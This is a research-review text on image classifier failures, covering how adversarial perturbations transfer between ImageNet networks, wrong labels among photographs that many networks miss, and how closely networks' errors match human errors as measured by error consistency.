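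Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied how well adversarial perturbations transfer between large ImageNet networks. Untargeted perturbations, which succeed if the network gives any wrong answer, transferred easily. Targeted perturbations, which succeed only if the network gives a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, hardly ever transferred when computed against a single network, but did so much more often when computed against several at once.

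Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) offer a geometric explanation for why perturbations transfer between networks in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and a network divides this space into one region per class. An adversarial perturbation moves the picture across a border between regions. The researchers found that the borders of two networks tend to lie closer to each other than to the picture, so a step across one border is likely to cross the other. Two networks also shared many of the directions in which a small step causes an error. But transfer is not inevitable, since the researchers constructed a set of handwritten digits on which perturbations did not transfer between two types of model.

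*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why separately trained networks have similar borders between classes. According to the paper, training pictures contain faint patterns that people overlook but that do help predict the class. Networks trained on similar pictures learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that adds the pattern for "cat" to a picture of a dog can mislead all of them.

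To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures so that a network assigned each one to a wrong class, then labelled each picture with that class. A new network trained on these pictures classified unaltered test pictures far better than chance, even though the training labels looked wrong to people. This could not have happened if the perturbations had been meaningless noise. This explanation resembles Jiang and colleagues' account of ordinary errors, in which networks that share many features make similar mistakes.

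### The two kinds of failure compared

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast ImageNet-A, which fooled every type of network they tested, with a study of 18 ImageNet networks by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in which most perturbations transferred only within one family of architectures. This suggests that natural failures recur more widely, but the comparison is unfair. The photographs were the hardest of a very large number of candidates and had passed a screen with two networks and ten crops. Perturbations also transfer better if they are made to fool several networks. When a single ResNet-50 fails on an ordinary photograph, other networks fail on it less often than the ImageNet-A results suggest, and ALIGN does so only about half the time.

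A fair test would use the same two networks and the same classes for both kinds of failure. It would also compare each result with the second network's usual error rate, since some errors would recur by chance. None of these studies ran such a test. The perturbation studies all appeared before ImageNet-A, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure how perturbations transfer between their networks.

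There is also little direct evidence on whether other networks repeat the wrong answer. Hendrycks and colleagues report only accuracy for the other networks, not how often they repeated the ResNet-50's wrong answer. Hacohen and colleagues found that separately trained ResNet-50 networks often gave the same wrong answer on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A natural wrong answer should recur more often than the class chosen for a targeted perturbation, because something visible in the photograph usually suggests it, whereas whoever computes a targeted perturbation can choose any class.

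People rarely misclassify either kind of image, but for different reasons. ImageNet-A contains photographs that people selected as clear, while adversarial perturbations are designed to be small. But the students still missed about 10% of ImageNet-A. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) also found, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, that perturbations which transfer between networks can influence people who see a picture for only a fraction of a second.

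Training a network to resist perturbations does not seem to help with natural failures. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained this way, and it got 1.68% on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.17% for the ordinary ResNet-50. If both kinds of failure came from the same faint patterns, this training should have helped, because it discourages networks from relying on them. Both scores are so close to zero that the small decrease is only weak evidence that such training does harm. It may reflect a general loss of accuracy, since this training often lowers accuracy overall.

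Image-text models have solved most of ImageNet-A but remain easy to fool with adversarial perturbations. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tries to make such models more resistant to perturbations and includes ImageNet-A among its test sets, so research on the two kinds of robustness overlaps. Progress on them is hard to compare, though, because ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photographs that older networks misclassified, while an attacker can compute new perturbations against each new model. The closest equivalent with natural photographs would be to select new ones that a current model misclassifies, and Guo's results suggest that this would require a very large supply of photographs.

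## Wrong labels among the images that every network misses

A failure screen keeps wrongly labelled photographs along with hard ones, because a model that correctly names the object in a mislabelled photograph counts as having failed. Any count of shared failures has the same problem, and only new labels can separate the two cases.

### Two rounds of relabelling

Researchers have relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs twice. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used networks to propose classes for each photograph and asked people to accept or reject them. Recent networks' improvements were substantially smaller when measured with the resulting labels, known as ReaL, than with the original labels.

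Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators and assigned them groups of related classes. The annotators studied each class and redefined it where necessary before labelling any photographs. They then drew boxes around the objects that stood out at first sight and belonged to an ImageNet class. According to the resulting labels, called ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the photographs show more than one class, and 3.8% show no ImageNet class at all. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", came from a wildlife biologist in Utah and shows a sidewinder, a species that looks almost identical.

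Russakovsky and colleagues had found only 5 wrong annotations in 1,500 test photographs. Lookalike species probably explain part of the difference, since a checker without special knowledge would accept a label that names the wrong one. The definition of an error also matters. The ReImageNet annotators boxed only objects that stood out, so a label that names something small in the background can count as wrong even if the object is there.

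The two sets of new labels often disagree about which original labels are wrong. Guo compared them on 48,912 photographs and found 3,008 original labels that were wrong according to both, 2,402 according to ReImageNet alone and 4,448 according to ReaL alone. The two sets agree on 86% of the photographs, but mostly that the original label is right. Their κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.39.

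ReaL's count is higher mainly because the raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of the photographs. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* says that Beyer and colleagues discarded 3,163 photographs, also 6%, because the raters disagreed. If these are the same photographs, as seems likely, Guo counts their uncertain labels as wrong, and the 15.7% error rate he reports under ReaL is too high.

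### What 66 networks all miss

For the main count, Guo used 66 public networks trained with ImageNet labels. They are a different group from the 66 networks that Mania and colleagues compared in 2019. All of them miss 1,892 validation photographs, or 3.8%. The ReImageNet annotators reached a definite decision on 1,833 of these:

| Finding | Share of the 1,833 photographs |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | 61% |
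| The label is correct, but the photograph shows several labelled objects | 26% |
| The label is correct and the photograph shows a single labelled object | 13% |

In the whole validation set, only 11.1% of the labels with a definite decision are wrong. For 71% of the 1,833 photographs, at least one of the 66 networks named a class that the annotators had found in the picture, so the networks' answers were often wrong only according to the original label. Only 204 photographs (11%) meet three conditions: the label is correct, there is a single object, and no network named a class that is present. For the other single-object photographs, some network presumably gave a duplicate class name, such as "laptop" for "notebook computer".

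The share of wrong labels among the photographs that all 66 networks miss is 69% according to ReaL, so the result does not depend on one set of annotators. But models assisted with both relabelings. The ReImageNet annotators saw 20 classes suggested by an image-text model and up to five boxes from an object detector. A label that 66 networks fail to predict is less likely to appear among such suggestions, so annotators may have overlooked the labelled object more often in these photographs. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced the annotators, but nobody has measured by how much. The rule about objects that stand out could also inflate the 61%, because small objects are hard for networks as well.

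The study itself also warrants caution. Guo is its only author, and language-model agents designed and ran the experiments under his direction. He has not yet released the code or the results for individual photographs, so other researchers cannot check the counts.

### Why stricter screens collect more wrong labels

Let π be the share of wrong labels before screening, f the share of all photographs that a screen keeps, and c the share of wrongly labelled photographs that it keeps. The wrongly labelled photographs that remain make up πc of the original set, so their share among the photographs kept is

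θ = πc/f

A single ResNet-50 misses 23.5% of the photographs, including about 59% of the wrongly labelled ones. This gives θ = 0.111 × 0.59/0.235, or 28%. Requiring all 66 networks to fail reduces f to 3.75%, but c only falls to 20.7%, so θ rises to 0.111 × 0.207/0.0375, or 61%. The two middle columns below are calculated from Guo's figures:

| Networks that must fail | Wrongly labelled photographs kept | Correctly labelled photographs kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
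|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 59% | 19% | 28% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 44% | 7% | 42% |
| All 66 | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |

From the first row to the last, the share of correctly labelled photographs that are kept falls by a factor of about 12, while the share of wrongly labelled ones falls by a factor of less than 3. If a photograph labelled "hammer" shows a hammer, even at an awkward angle or in a cluttered scene, at least one of 66 networks will probably recognise it. But if it shows an axe, a network that recognises the axe is marked wrong.

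The table also shows that networks often reproduce wrong labels. The ResNet-50 gives the same wrong label as the dataset for about 41% of the wrongly labelled photographs, and at least one of the 66 networks does so for 79%. The training labels probably contain similar mistakes. A network that reproduces a wrong label is scored as correct, so wrong labels can hide shared failures as well as create false ones.

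A strict failure screen works much like software for finding label errors. Guo ranked the photographs by the networks' average confidence in the label and took as many from the bottom of the list as the screen had selected. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were also in the screen's selection.

### Where the fitted curve fails

Guo fitted a curve that predicts θ, the share of wrong labels among the photographs a screen keeps, from f, the fraction of photographs it keeps. For screens that require more networks to fail, the curve is roughly c = 1.48 · f^0.58, where c is the fraction of all wrong labels that the screen keeps. Halving the number of photographs kept therefore multiplies θ by 1.34. For the screen that requires all 66 networks to fail, the curve predicts a θ of 65%, compared with the measured 61%.

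The curve also predicts the results of screens built from image-text models and from networks trained first on much larger collections, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points for each group. These tests used new models but the same photographs. The next table compares predictions with measurements for the rules behind three published benchmarks, applied to ImageNet validation photographs, and for three screens on ImageNet-V2:

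| Screen | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D: four models fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard: CLIP fails on 324 crops | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A: a ResNet-50 fails on ten crops, 200 classes allowed | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2: one ResNet-50 fails | 27% | 27% |
| ImageNet-V2: at least 50 of 66 fail | 33% | 43% |
| ImageNet-V2: all 66 fail | 46% | 67% |

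The large miss for ImageNet-A comes from restricting the answers to 200 classes. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the ten-crop rule keeps 6.9% of the photographs, and 28% of these have wrong labels. With 200 classes, it keeps 2.3%, and 24% of these have wrong labels. The restriction prevents confusions at about the same rate for correctly and wrongly labelled photographs, so the rule looks much stricter but is no better at selecting wrong labels.

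On CIFAR-10, the curve predicts too few wrong labels. Only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the most common answer among about 50 people. The strictest screens, built from the most accurate type of classifier, keep between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those images have wrong labels. The best of these classifiers misses only 0.8% of the test images, so the screens keep few correctly labelled images, and wrong labels make up a larger share of what is kept.

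For ImageNet-V2, the result depends on who judges the labels. The measured values in the table come from human judgments. Guo also had two vision-language models judge the photographs and corrected for the models' known error rates. By that measure, 53% of the photographs that all 66 networks miss have wrong labels. The corresponding prediction of 58% was too high, whereas the prediction for the human judgments was too low.

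Across all of ImageNet-V2, 11.9% of the original labels are wrong according to the human labels. The figure for the ImageNet validation set is higher, at 15.7%, according to ReaL, which used a similar procedure. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain why networks do worse on ImageNet-V2, although different people relabelled the two sets and may have applied different standards.

### Whether label errors cause the agreement

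Meding and colleagues concluded that label errors amplify the division of photographs into trivial and impossible ones but do not cause it. They described the effect on the number of impossible photographs as minor. This conclusion seems to conflict with a figure of 61%, but the two studies identified errors differently and used very different screens.

Meding and colleagues used software that flags a label when a model's predictions contradict it. They also used a published list of label errors, compiled by having crowd workers check photographs flagged in this way. The error rate based on that list is about 6%, half the ReImageNet rate. Nobody checked the photographs that the software did not flag, whereas the ReImageNet annotators looked at every photograph.

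Also, far fewer networks had to fail, either all 13 closely related ones or at least ten of eleven dissimilar ones. The resulting groups of impossible photographs make up 14.3% and 11.5% of the validation set, and two of Guo's screens select groups of almost the same size. One contains the 14.6% of photographs that at least 40 of his 66 networks miss, and 38% of these have wrong labels. The other contains the 11.5% that at least 50 miss, and 42% of these have wrong labels.

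If the proportion is similar in the earlier study, about two fifths of its impossible photographs have wrong labels, so label errors have more than a minor influence. But removing 38% of the 7,150 photographs that all 13 networks missed would still leave more than 4,400, far more than chance would produce. The later figures therefore support Meding and colleagues' main point that label errors do not create the division.

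The formula κ = Var(ε)/(m(1 − m)), where m is the mean error rate, gives another estimate of how much wrong labels matter. Suppose a ResNet-50 run has an error rate of 0.59 on every wrongly labelled photograph and 0.19 on every other one. With 11% of the labels wrong, the mean error is 0.234 and the variance is 0.11 × 0.89 × 0.40², or about 0.016. Two runs would then have a κ of 0.09.

Wrong labels could contribute more if every run missed exactly the same wrongly labelled photographs, but even then κ would reach only 0.24. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' figures give a κ of 0.76 for two ResNet-50 networks with different starting weights. Most of the agreement between such networks must therefore come from photographs with correct labels, although many of these show several objects.

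Wrong labels account for a larger share of mistakes in more accurate networks. In Guo's data, they account for 18% of AlexNet's mistakes and 42% of the mistakes made by the most accurate of the 66 networks. Missing labels for additional objects follow a related pattern. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* examined 962 models and found that a growing share of their mistakes, up to 60%, were correct answers under multi-label scoring. The networks in the 2021 study had an average accuracy of 69%, so a larger share of their failures were probably real mistakes than in more accurate networks.

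Meding and colleagues also tested whether ambiguous labels explain why only some networks miss certain photographs. Crowd workers had disagreed about 9% of these photographs, compared with 8.8% of the whole set. This is weak evidence, because the crowd workers only saw photographs that the software had flagged. In a separate experiment, four people gave the same answer for 85% of 607 photographs that only some networks miss, so most of these are evidently not ambiguous to people.

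### Label quality in ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

Guo traced 5,646 images in ImageNet-Hard, about half of the benchmark, to their originals in the validation set. ReImageNet has a definite decision for 5,464 of them, and 32% of those show none of the classes that ImageNet-Hard accepts as answers. The benchmark's builders had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

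Wrong labels can lower or raise a model's measured accuracy. When Guo added the classes found by the ReImageNet annotators to the accepted answers, the best model's accuracy on this half of the benchmark rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. But this scoring still gives a model credit for returning a wrong original label. When only the classes found in each picture counted, the model's accuracy on the 4,767 images that show an ImageNet class rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for some answers and lost credit for others that matched a wrong label.

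The other half of ImageNet-Hard has not been independently relabelled. A single volunteer judged 200 of its images for Guo and considered 41% of the 143 decidable labels wrong. The figure was 66% for images from ObjectNet, but ObjectNet's labels do not depend on anyone recognising the picture, so many of those objects are probably hard to recognise rather than wrongly labelled.

ImageNet-A seems to have a much lower share of wrong labels. The same volunteer estimated that 10% of its labels are wrong, based on the 140 that could be decided (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). Guo concludes that wrong labels are not measurably more common in ImageNet-A than in the validation set, where 11.1% are wrong. A fairer comparison is with validation photographs of the same 200 classes, of which 6.5% have wrong labels. The volunteer also missed some wrong labels in a control test, and correcting for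 this raises the ImageNet-A estimate to 14% (interval 7% to 25%). Wrong labels may therefore still be moderately more common in ImageNet-A. Even so, the graduate students who chose clear pictures for ImageNet-A probably removed many wrong labels, because when the screen alone is applied to validation photographs, 24% of those left have wrong labels.

Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in several benchmarks without relabelling them. They selected photographs for which GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. That answer conflicted with ReImageNet for 2.57% of the selected validation photographs of the ImageNet-A classes, and with the benchmark's label for 14.8% of the 3,541 selected photographs in ImageNet-A itself. They attribute the difference to label errors, which gives an estimate of 433 mislabelled photographs, or 5.8% of ImageNet-A. The same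 method gives an estimate of 436 errors each for ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

They call these figures lower bounds, but that is true only if the two models share no more real failures on the new photographs than on ordinary ones. This is doubtful for a benchmark made of photographs that other networks misclassified, and for ObjectNet, whose unusual viewpoints and backgrounds make objects harder to recognise. Some of the supposed label errors may be shared failures.

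### Mistakes that remain after expert review

*When does dough become a bagel?* reviews every apparent mistake made by ViT-3B, a transformer with three billion weights and 89.5% top-1 accuracy, on about 20,000 validation photographs. Experts had already listed all the valid answers they could find for these photographs. ViT-3B still made 676 apparent mistakes, but a panel of five researchers decided that 298 of them (44%) were correct or unclear answers, or came from problematic labels.

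This left 378 mistakes. The panel called 41% of them major, meaning that someone who knew the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. In 78% of the mistakes, the network confused similar things. These included cases where the object had no ImageNet class, such as a chinchilla that the network called a hamster.

The panel then reviewed a second network, Greedy Soups, which has 90.9% top-1 accuracy, and found that it had misclassified 249 photographs. The published counts imply that ViT-3B gave the same wrong answer on 143 of them. If the two networks had failed independently, they would both have missed only about five. Very accurate networks therefore still share many failures after experts have corrected the labels.

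The training data explain some of these failures. The panel found that 797 validation photographs also appear in the training set, always with a different label. A network that memorises the training label will be marked wrong on the validation copy. Removing the duplicates from the training set and retraining a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on these photographs from 26.9% to 40.2%, or about 106 more correct answers. That was still far below its usual 76.0%, mainly because only one label per photograph counted as correct. When any valid label counted, it was right on 82.1% of the duplicated photographs, compared with 84.6% overall.

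Other mistakes seem to come from gaps in the training data. ViT-3B labeled a photograph of a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. The ten training photographs most similar to it in the network's internal representations all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

To test later models, the panel selected 68 photographs, called ImageNet-M, on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. CoCa, which was not used in the selection, classified 42 correctly after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Most older networks, going back to AlexNet, classified between 10 and 25 correctly, so some networks avoid obvious mistakes that the best models make.

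Guo's 444 hard photographs, on which ReImageNet and ReaL both found the labelled class and no other, come from the middle one of three screens. The accuracies are averages for the 36 models that took no part in the screening, which reach 79% on the whole validation set:

| Networks that must fail | Photographs kept by the screen | Confirmed by both relabelings | Average accuracy before confirmation | Average accuracy on confirmed photographs |
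|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 694 | 28% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 444 | 22% | 44% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 41 | 7% | 25% |

On ImageNet-V2, where only one relabelling was available, the same models averaged 45% on 265 confirmed photographs and 72% on the whole set.

The check confirmed only 41 photographs, partly because it is strict. It excludes every photograph with several objects and many on which the two relabelings disagree, so the true number of correctly labelled photographs that all 66 networks miss may be higher. The best of the 36 other models classified 49% of the 41 correctly.

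## Comparison with human errors

People can work out what most disputed photographs show if they have enough time, but they make mistakes at a glance, and researchers can compare these mistakes with those of networks. If people and networks fail on the same images, the cause is probably in the images. If networks share errors with each other but not with people, the cause is more likely something the networks have in common, such as their training photographs.

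### Brief views of altered pictures

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency (κ) for this comparison. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "car", "dog" or "chair". The researchers converted the networks' answers to the same categories by averaging the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in each. An answer that confused two breeds of dog, a typical error on ImageNet, therefore counted as correct.

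Most of the pictures were heavily altered. There were 160 edge drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images, for which only the category of the shape counted as correct, not that of the texture. The results for the cue-conflict images were:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
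| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a recurrent network, meaning that it feeds some of its output back in for further processing. Its designers modelled it on the primate visual system, and it had done very well on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely networks resemble primate brains and behaviour. But its errors were much like those of an ordinary ResNet-50, and were no closer to human errors than ResNet-50's were.

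Networks also agreed with each other more than people did on the edge drawings and silhouettes. The highest κ between any two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on edge drawings. This value probably overstates how similar these two are, because it is the maximum of many pairs and was measured on only 160 drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks and people very likely use different strategies.

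### What the accuracy gap does to κ

The networks were far less accurate than the people on two of the three sets, and unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. The last column below applies the formula for this cap to the published accuracies:

| Pictures | People's average accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Edge drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
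| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

On edge drawings, κ between ResNet-50 and a typical person could not exceed 0.05, whichever drawings the person missed, because their accuracies were so different. On cue-conflict images, the measured κ was 0.068, more than half of the maximum possible 0.12. This value implies that people missed about 25% of the images that ResNet-50 missed and 10% of those it got right, so some of the same images were hard for both. The cap hardly affects the comparisons between networks, because their accuracies were similar.

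The accuracies are still good evidence that ResNet-50 and people treat cue-conflict images differently, and the κ of 0.07 adds little to that evidence. People named the shape 78% of the time, while ResNet-50 mostly named the texture.

Because accuracy limits how high κ can be, it is also harder to tell whether better networks make errors more like people's. Across 16 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy had higher κ with people on silhouettes, but not on edge drawings or cue-conflict images. AlexNet classified 43% of the silhouettes correctly and ResNet-152 classified 56%, which raises the highest possible κ from 0.40 to 0.59. The better networks' higher κ on silhouettes may therefore be partly due to their higher accuracy on those images.

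The same applies to networks trained to rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on different amounts of stylized pictures. As the share of shape answers (among answers that matched either the shape or the texture) rose from 21% to 81%, κ with people on cue-conflict images rose from 0.066 to 0.195. Since shape answers count as correct, the increase in shape answers also narrowed the accuracy gap.

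### Ordinary photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also used unaltered ImageNet photographs, for which they had answers from only two people. The people and networks were about equally accurate, at roughly 96%, so differences in accuracy do not distort this comparison. Better networks had a slightly lower κ with people (R² = 0.21).

This result is very weak evidence. With only two people, the human baseline is a single pair. On 1,000 photographs, a person and a network that are each 96% accurate would make about 40 errors each and share only one or two by chance, so κ depends on a few photographs. The decline in κ with accuracy may also be an artefact, because κ falls to zero as one classifier approaches 100% accuracy.

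In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared people and networks on many more unaltered pictures. They used CIFAR-10 training images, each labelled by three people recruited online. They trained networks on 40,000 of the images with 13 methods designed to cope with wrong labels, then tested them on another 10,000. The three sets of human labels were 82% to 83% accurate, and the networks reached 84.5% to 90.0%.

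Liu and colleagues took equal numbers of pictures that a classifier had got right and wrong, and counted how often another classifier gave the same answer. The score was 0.46 to 0.49 between networks and people, and 0.59 to 1.0 between networks. Networks still agreed more with each other than with people when they had learned from different sets of human labels or had different architectures.

These scores are hard to compare with κ, but other figures in the study make it possible to calculate κ. For several pairs, Liu and colleagues report how often at least one of the two was right. The remaining pictures are those that both missed:

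| Pair | Both wrong | Expected from independent errors | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with standard training, and people | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.10 |
| Most accurate network, and people | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| The same two networks with each other | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.56 |

The accuracy gap cannot explain the low values in the first two rows, since the network with standard training could have reached a κ of 0.89 with people. The 0.56 is also a conservative estimate of agreement between networks, because the study reports the partner network that added the most correct answers. On unaltered pictures, these networks therefore shared far more failures with each other than with people.

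The human labels were noisy, however. A majority vote of the three sets raised accuracy from about 82% to 91%, so roughly half of the errors in one set were ones most people would not make. Many were probably slips by hurried workers. A network could share such errors only by chance, even if its vision were very similar to a person's.

Liu and colleagues found that agreement between networks differed significantly from agreement between people, and from agreement between networks and people. They do not report a test of whether people agreed with each other more than with the networks, which is the comparison that matters most here.

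Pictures that are hard for people are usually hard for networks too, but many that are hard for networks are not especially hard for people. When Liu and colleagues sorted pictures by how confident the networks were, the networks' accuracy rose steeply with confidence, while people's accuracy rose only about a ninth as fast. When they sorted pictures by how long people took to label them, or by how much about 50 people disagreed on the label, both people and networks did worse on the harder ones. Consistent with this, Meding and colleagues' observers could pick out photographs that networks would miss, and Recht and colleagues' students correctly classified most of the images that many networks missed.

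Because people and networks share so few errors, human labels can improve a network's accuracy even when people are less accurate. Liu and colleagues replaced a network's answer with a human label whenever the network's confidence was low. This raised the accuracy of the network with standard training from 85.0% to 90.1%. Using another network instead of human labels raised it to at most 87.3%, although some of the available networks were much more accurate than the human labels.

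### Larger training sets

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* extended the laboratory comparison to 17 sets of altered pictures, with 85,120 answers from 90 people. The sets included sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures, and pictures with added noise, blur or reduced contrast. It tested 52 models, including standard convolutional networks, vision transformers, self-supervised networks, CLIP, and networks trained on up to 940 million pictures.

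The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the sets, but κ with people improved less consistently. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures, a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly, and models trained on much more data came closer to people in both accuracy and κ. On the other 12 sets, more accurate models did not have higher κ with people.

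The cap on κ could produce much of this division. People were more accurate than the models on the five sets with progress, but the models had overtaken people on the other 12. If people get 75% of the pictures right, a model's highest possible κ rises from 0.50 to 0.88 when its accuracy improves from 50% to 70%, but falls from 0.86 to 0.50 when its accuracy improves from 80% to 90%. More training data would then seem to make a model more human-like on some sets and not on others, even if it had the same effect on the model's vision in both cases.

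CLIP had the highest κ with people overall. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL, a network trained on 940 million pictures, had more errors in common with people than with standard networks. Training set size alone does not seem to explain CLIP's result, because Noisy Student learned from 300 million pictures, compared with CLIP's 400 million, and had a low κ with people. But Noisy Student was also much more accurate than people, which lowers the highest κ it could have with them.

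Better labels do not seem to be the explanation either. The researchers had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but the resulting model was no more robust to altered pictures than a normally trained ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own image-text method also did badly, so the method seems to help only with a suitable architecture. Both tests measured robustness, though, so they are weaker evidence about why CLIP's errors resemble people's.

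The earlier comparison of networks trained on ordinary and stylized pictures suggested that networks make similar errors because they learn the same easy clues from the same training data. This would also explain why changing the training data can make a network's errors more like people's, while changing the architecture does not.

### Distortions that web-trained models have not seen

Models trained on pictures from the web have probably seen many blurred and noisy ones, so doing well on them may reflect familiarity. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture instead of 200 milliseconds.

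The best model and the best person were about equally accurate on three of the distortions. On the other three, which covered parts of the object or changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern, the best model was far more accurate. Yet κ between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on older pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become better without becoming more human-like, and that they now succeed by "super-human strategies".

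The low κ is weaker support for this than it seems, because a model that is far more accurate than people cannot have a high κ with them. If a person got half the pictures right and a model got 90% right, κ could not exceed 0.2. The conclusion is safer for distortions where models and people were about equally accurate. The 11,400 answers also come to only 600 per person, or 20 per combination of distortion and strength if they were spread evenly.

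Li and colleagues also trained a large vision transformer on pictures with these distortions. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on the sticker pictures and from 45% to 81% on the mosaics. The pictures therefore still held enough information for a correct answer, and many of the model's earlier failures came from gaps in its training.

### Matching the difficulty for people

A setting such as "blur of strength 5" does not measure how hard a picture is for people, and averaging over all settings mixes easy pictures with ones that are impossible to recognize. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorted the distortions by their effect on people. All its human answers come from *Partial success* and cover 14 kinds of alteration.

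They converted each accuracy a to its log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), and measured how far a distortion lowered people's average:

Δ = (average log-odds with the distortion − average without it) / standard deviation without it

On undistorted pictures, the average log-odds was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28 between people. A distortion that lowered accuracy to 70% would have log-odds of 0.85 and a Δ of −4.6. At 50% accuracy, Δ would be −7.6.

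A statistical clustering method divided the conditions into four groups: nearly undistorted, mild, severe and extreme. People were only guessing in the extreme group, so Xu and colleagues left it out when they ranked 31 models. For the ranking, they averaged κ with a second measure, misclassification agreement, and divided the result by the agreement between people in the same condition. Misclassification agreement is how often two classifiers give the same wrong answer on images that both miss, corrected for chance.

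| Model type | Mild distortions | Severe distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text models, such as CLIP and BLIP | Close to people | Close to people |
| Convolutional networks | About as close as image-text models | Least close |
| Vision transformers | Least close | About as close as image-text models |

"Close" is relative here, since no model came near the agreement between people.

Image-text models were thus the most consistently human-like, but training on language may not be the reason. They were also trained on far larger datasets than the convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers, which were trained only on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

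Sorting by human difficulty holds people's accuracy roughly constant within a group, but the models' accuracies still differ. Vision transformers were often more accurate than the other models on mild distortions, and convolutional networks did very badly on some severe ones. Both differences lower κ with people, so they may explain part of the reversal between the two groups.

The wrong answers suggest that accuracy alone does not explain the reversal. When convolutional networks and people both misclassified a severely distorted image, they rarely gave the same wrong answer. Under mild distortions, several models agreed with people on wrong answers nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Some altered pictures evidently lead people and networks to the same wrong answer.

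People also agreed less with each other as the distortions became more severe. With mild distortions, they tended to miss the same images and give the same wrong answers. A low κ between a model and people means less when distortions are severe, because people's answers have less in common for a model to match.

### Rankings that the data cannot settle

Researchers usually reported κ without confidence intervals until Klein and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping. They drew images at random from the original set, allowing the same image to be drawn more than once, then recalculated κ. They did this thousands of times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

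For two classifiers with a true κ of 0.5, the interval is about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, which is roughly the gap between people and models in *Partial success*. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so it would be about 0.3 at the 160 trials used for edge drawings and silhouettes. Intervals are also wider when both classifiers make few errors. By a standard formula for the sampling error of κ, two classifiers with 96% accuracy need about five times as many images as two with 75% accuracy for the same precision. This is one reason ordinary photographs have provided so little evidence about human errors.

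Averaging over many distortions makes the results more precise, but not enough to rank most models. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 52 models from *Partial success*, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, but the broad order was fairly stable. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. Klein and colleagues give this share as 88%, which is τ itself.

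In the Brain-Score ranking by κ, a version of CLIP came first, but given the intervals around the scores, any of the top ten models could have been second. The intervals are approximate because Brain-Score does not store the models' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate those answers. The main finding of *Partial success*, that people agree with each other more than with any model, held up in the reanalysis.

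Several studies now put CLIP or other image-text models closest to people, but their results are not independent, because Brain-Score and Xu and colleagues both use the human answers from *Partial success*. If the people or pictures in those experiments favoured image-text models, all three rankings would share the bias.

### From errors to strategies

Similar errors do not prove a similar strategy, and Xu and colleagues' results may be an example. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, yet their errors were relatively close to people's when pictures were mildly distorted. Texture and shape usually still indicate the same object in such pictures, so a classifier that uses texture can succeed and fail on much the same pictures as one that uses shape.

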